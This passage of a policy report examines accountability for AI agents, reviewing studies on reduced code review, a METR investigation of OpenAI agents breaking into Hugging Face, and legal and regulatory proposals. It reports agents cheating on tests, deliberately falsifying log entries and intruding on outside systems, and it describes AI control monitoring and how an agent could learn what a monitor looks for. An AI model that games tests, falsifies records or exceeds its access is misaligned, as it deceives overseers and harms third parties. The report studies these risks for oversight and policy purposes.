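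The share of changes that reversed earlier work fell slightly. In the days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. This partly supports the existing review system, since the company produced about three times as much code as in early 2025 and quality did not visibly collapse.

But review had changed in the meantime. The share of code changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review went from about 19% of changes to 84%. If those shares apply to the threefold increase in volume, roughly nine times as many changes went into use with no human review. The number of changes with a written human comment also rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more but had too much to read.

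This may have been a sensible use of the company's reviewers' time, but it may also have left problems that will surface later, because reversals reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed and decided to undo. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss security holes, outages and code that nobody will understand later. The company was also unusually keen on AI and had much new code. Software is a favourable case because automatic tests catch many errors and a team can usually restore the old version, whereas a law firm can't undo the other side's reading of a privileged memo.

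Other studies found similar gaps in checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered between 54,000 and 162,000 code changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Reviewers' comments per line of code also roughly halved, even on work that showed no sign of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the accepted changes that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

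AI reviewers may fill part of this gap. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer that was the same model as the agents it checked approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a model can recognise a kind of cheating that it will also commit. But a reviewer is less likely to notice an honest mistake that it would have made itself.

### Where AI is easier to oversee than staff

Some differences make AI agents easier to supervise than people. A firm can have an agent record everything it does, as Kolt points out, and can often read the reasoning steps it writes as it works. No employer has anything similar for a clerk. METR could reconstruct the break-in hour by hour because the agents left detailed records.

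At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR studied, about 7%, contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, and it saw no sign that agents had rewritten the main record afterwards. Still, a firm should keep its logs where its agents can't reach them. The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since it may not reflect what actually produced an action.

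The records were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large part of the data, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR thought that a careful human with enough time would have done better, but that the investigation would have been impossible without the assistants. A complete log is much less useful to a small law firm or a hospital that can't afford to have it read.

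Repeatable tests are probably the bigger advantage. Vaid could put the same model through the same task dozens of times, change one sentence and see the effect. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite information about what its grader wanted. Nobody can run such tests on a clerk, who remembers the last test and knows that her manager is watching. A bank could run a simpler test by giving its refund agent the same complaints with and without a colleague's bad example in the notes. Ordinary validation doesn't require the bad example, so the bank would have to think of including it.

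An AI agent can also be withdrawn faster than a person. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, without notice periods or appeals. A firm that depends on an agent will find this harder, so it needs a tested substitute. In one of Vaid's experiments, replacing the agent also removed most of the effect of having seen a cheat accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate was 39%.

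But the replacement must not learn the same misbehavior from the old agent's records. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, about a third of the agents copied a cheat from the shared record even though it was almost always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop cheats from spreading. Until this is tested, a firm that switches off a misbehaving agent should also check what that agent left behind for the next one to read.

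## Proposals to repair or replace the borrowed rules

Lawyers, regulators and AI companies have proposed ways to close these gaps. They disagree mainly about who can best prevent the harm: courts that decide who pays afterwards, regulators that follow the supply chain, examiners who work inside the developer, or the security staff of the firm that uses the AI.

### Keep tort law and adjust it

Tort law makes people pay for harm they wrongly cause to others. Some scholars think AI is too unpredictable for it and have proposed legal personhood for AI systems, or the strict rules that apply to abnormally dangerous activities. Herbosch (2025) disagrees in *Liability for AI Agents*, arguing that AI resembles ordinary products in most ways that matter and that courts need targeted changes instead of a new system.

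A common worry is that causation will be hard to prove, because nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer. Herbosch replies that medical malpractice cases raise a similar problem, since a badly treated patient might have died anyway. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant leaves out a warning, which cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, and he dies. Of 100 such patients, 75 would die with the mistake and 60 without it, so the mistake accounts for only 15 of the 75 deaths, or 20%. His family would lose under the ordinary rule, because they would have to show that the mistake probably caused his death. Many American courts instead allow a claim for the lost chance, which would not require anyone to explain the model's reasoning. If full damages were $1 million, the family would get 15% of that, or $150,000.

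Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, whereas someone harmed by a bad design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The change would help a patient harmed by an X-ray tool whose maker trained it on mislabelled images. But a manufacturing defect normally means that one item differs from the rest, as a cracked bottle does, and every copy of the tool has the same flaw. Courts would have to decide what the training data should have looked like, which is close to a question about design.

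He thinks the case is harder when the benefits of AI go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose each AI prescription renewal earns the company $4, causes $10 of expected harm and saves hospitals and insurers $100. A company that had to pay for all the harm would lose money on a service that leaves society better off, unless it could charge the hospitals and insurers.

The main weakness of tort law is that somebody has to notice the harm and sue. The family of a patient who died may sue. A bank customer wrongly refused $40 almost certainly won't, and her contract may bar her from joining a class action. A client whose lawyer's AI agent dropped an important case may never find out.

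### Treat the AI as an employee, or limit it with software

A stranger harmed by a firm's AI agent may be unable to identify either a defect or a careless person. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior proposes treating the AI like an employee, so that the firm is vicariously liable for it whether or not the firm was careless. Lawyers in England have concluded that vicarious liability can't apply to AI, so a court or Parliament there would have to accept the analogy before a firm could be held liable this way.

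It is less clear who the employer would be. Courts face the same question when an agency nurse injures a patient, and they usually ask who controlled her work. Mihailis Diamantis proposes in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company be held responsible for an algorithm it substantially controls and benefits from. A bank that uses an AI agent to handle refunds sets the agent's task and saves on wages, but the developer shapes the agent's behavior and can change it with an update, so both might qualify.

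An employer is also generally not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing her own ends, as when a delivery driver crashes on a detour to see a friend. An AI agent doesn't have personal ends of this kind. If a firm tells one to find a competitor's prices and it breaks into the competitor's computers, it is still doing the job in a sense. A broad rule that made firms liable in such cases would give them a strong reason to limit their agents. It would also make a small clinic pay for a flaw it had no means of finding, and leave it to recover the money from a supplier with far more bargaining power.

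Deven Desai and Mark Riedl also want people to stay responsible and reject personhood for AI. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they point out that software already controls other software. A program that books a flight must use the airline's interface, which accepts only certain requests, and then a payment system, which can demand the cardholder's approval. The airline can refuse a faulty request without knowing anything about the agent that sent it.

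Interfaces built for programs would help the bank whose customers bring their own AI agents, since the bank could write the rules of access. But they mostly check whether an agent may do something, and much less whether it should. An instruction to move £50,000 into a share fund is valid even if the customer needs the money for her mortgage next spring. Some agents also use ordinary websites as a person would, bypassing these interfaces.

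### Regulate the suppliers

A bank or hospital can't control risks that only its AI developer knows about, so Reed and colleagues propose extending the rules that govern such customers to their suppliers. The mildest way to do this is through contracts. The Financial Conduct Authority requires a British financial firm that outsources work to make sure its supplier discloses any development that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. These duties fall on the firm, but outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms for financial customers.

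With the same approach, a bank could learn of a model update before its refund agent starts wrongly denying refunds. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist, because the main risk with an agent is that it does something unforeseen. That risk is a good reason for a developer not to guarantee an agent's conduct, but it doesn't justify refusing to announce its own updates.

Regulators could also supervise suppliers directly, as Britain can under its critical third parties regime. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on them. But a regulator would have to combine reports from every bank and supplier to find shared risks, and it may not have the experts to do this. Reed and colleagues suggest the law might require the large AI providers to do this analysis, since their staff understand the models best.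 The provider would then be looking for reasons to restrict its own product, so somebody independent would still have to check the analysis.

Reed and colleagues warn most strongly about regulators in many countries each extending their own rules to the same few developers. Financial regulators coordinate well across borders, but rules on online content differ sharply. A foreign government may also object, as the United States did in its response to a British consultation on children's lives online. The British regulators plan to cooperate with a supplier's home authority. Reed and colleagues think this could work where that authority has similar rules, but the United States largely lacks them for now.

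The paper also proposes that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. When a rule requires "reasonable care", a judge can imagine herself in a person's position, but not in a model's. Under the proposed standard, people in the trade could give evidence about how well a human would perform. Britain's self-driving law already uses a similar test, the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". Society might accept a lower standard where the AI supplies something scarce. For example, it might accept a diagnostic tool that is slightly worse than the average specialist but greatly shortens the wait.

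The standard is easy to understand, but a test based on averages would miss correlated failure. Regulators would need a separate limit on how many people a single fault could affect before somebody stopped it.

Finally, Reed and colleagues want supervisors to monitor systems while they run, with live access to logs and perhaps the authority to suspend the systems. Other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring. This monitoring would catch the investment firm's bad advice sooner than a complaint could, provided the monitoring system didn't share the adviser's weakness.

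### Examiners inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need earlier and broader access. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester who sees only the model can't assess.

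In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR also estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. It added that if later models seemed to misbehave less, they might only have become better at hiding it, and that testing this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

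In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but outsiders can read the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the METR employees to resident bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they oversee.

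OpenAI announced its own version in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, and says Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

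The comparison with bank examiners holds in some respects and fails in others:

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any bank record, by law | Like Anthropic's own risk teams, by agreement | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on any more |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential, though formal orders are usually public | Publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Publishes its findings, except results on internal-only models |
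| Redaction | The bank has no say | Anthropic can require it, and decides what falls within agreed categories | OpenAI can request it, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full text |
| Power to order changes | The agency can order changes, fine the bank and remove managers | None | None |

The public therefore learns more from METR than from a bank examiner, at least in principle. The first large test came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. METR could disclose that this had happened and describe in general terms what was missing, although some redactions were hard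 to describe without revealing what they covered.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give them the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. MPs wouldn't normally see a confidential file on a bank either, but a public authority, which answers to Parliament, would have written that file and could act on it.

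Gyges (2026) had predicted trouble in September, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant. METR itself disclosed those ties, including that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Disclosure helps readers judge METR's reports but gives METR no power over a company that ignores them.

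The complaint about OpenAI's programme, by contrast, was that it offered less than promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think it falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, pledged in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if the company formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like contract work.

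Legal power doesn't guarantee a good result, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors. A published report like METR's, which customers, journalists and legislators could read, might have been more useful than confidential warnings the bank was slow to address.

For the cases in finance, law and medicine, the bigger limitation is that the evaluators mostly study whether models deceive their developers, evade controls or accelerate AI research. A bank would learn something useful from a finding that a model games its tests, but it would not learn whether the model refuses refunds to the wrong customers.

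### The SAFE AI Act

Congress could write evaluators' powers into law so that no company could withdraw them. The SAFE AI Act would do that, but on 4 December 2026 it was still a discussion draft, which legislators circulate before introducing a bill. It had one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

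The liability provision addresses harm to outsiders who have no contract with the developer. Hugging Face, for example, was not part of the test during which OpenAI's agents broke into it. Under such a rule, it could presumably claim damages from OpenAI without identifying the employee who should have foreseen the attack.

The provision looks less suitable where several companies shaped what the AI did. If a hospital's instruction to be brief leads its AI assistant to leave out a warning, the developer may have done nothing wrong. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download and modify has even less control. Lawmakers could divide liability according to who changed what, but victims would then face some of the arguments about fault that the provision was meant to spare them.

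### Treat the model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. He also thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

This approach borrows from how firms guard against their own staff. A bank limits the damage any clerk can do, because even an honest clerk may one day steal, take a bribe or open a malicious email. Besides the $50 cap and a log that the refund agent can't edit, the firm could give the agent a login that opens only the account in dispute and expires when the case closes. A different system would have to approve any new payee.

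This approach doesn't depend on the agent's character or fear of dismissal, so it suits AI better than rules based on training and discipline. Redwood Research tested a related idea, called AI control, in 2023. The researchers assumed that a strong model might be trying to slip hidden flaws into computer code. A weaker, trusted model scored how suspicious each piece of code looked, and people used their limited checking time on the pieces with the highest scores.

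Such sorting can greatly improve detection. Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day and its staff can check 100. If staff pick at random, they have a 1% chance of seeing any particular bad action, and about a 5% chance of catching at least one of five. If they instead check the 100 actions a monitor ranks as most suspicious, and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of including each bad action, the chance of catching at least one rises to 97%. That figure would be lower if an agent had learned what the monitor looks for.

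Insider controls can also fail, as OpenAI's isolation of its agents did before the Hugging Face break-in. Tight permissions limit an agent's ability to handle cases nobody planned for, which is part of the reason firms buy agents, and a small law firm may have no security staff to manage those permissions. Microsoft has a commercial reason to recommend these controls because it sells software for them.

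The approach also does little about bad judgement within permitted limits, such as an agent refusing to pay a customer the $40 she is owed.

### Registers and insurance

A firm can set limits for its own agents but often can't identify somebody else's. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that would let people know which system they are dealing with and see information such as its incident history. A bank could use one to find out who is responsible for an agent that logs in as one of its customers. Careless or dishonest operators would have little reason to adopt identifiers unless banks and websites turned away agents without them.

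Insurance could put a price on the risk of using AI. Lior argues in *Insuring AI* (2022) that insurers can influence how firms use AI, just as they encourage fire safety by charging less to insure a building with sprinklers. An insurer might ask a clinic to retest its AI assistant after every update, which many regulators haven't required.

Correlated failure makes this cover hard to sell. Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of paying more than $50 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail together, the expected cost is unchanged, but the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance of owing $1 billion. Late in 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude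 AI risks from the policies they sell to companies. An insurer that stayed in the market would probably want to limit how many hospitals it covered on any one model, so it would need to know which model each hospital used.
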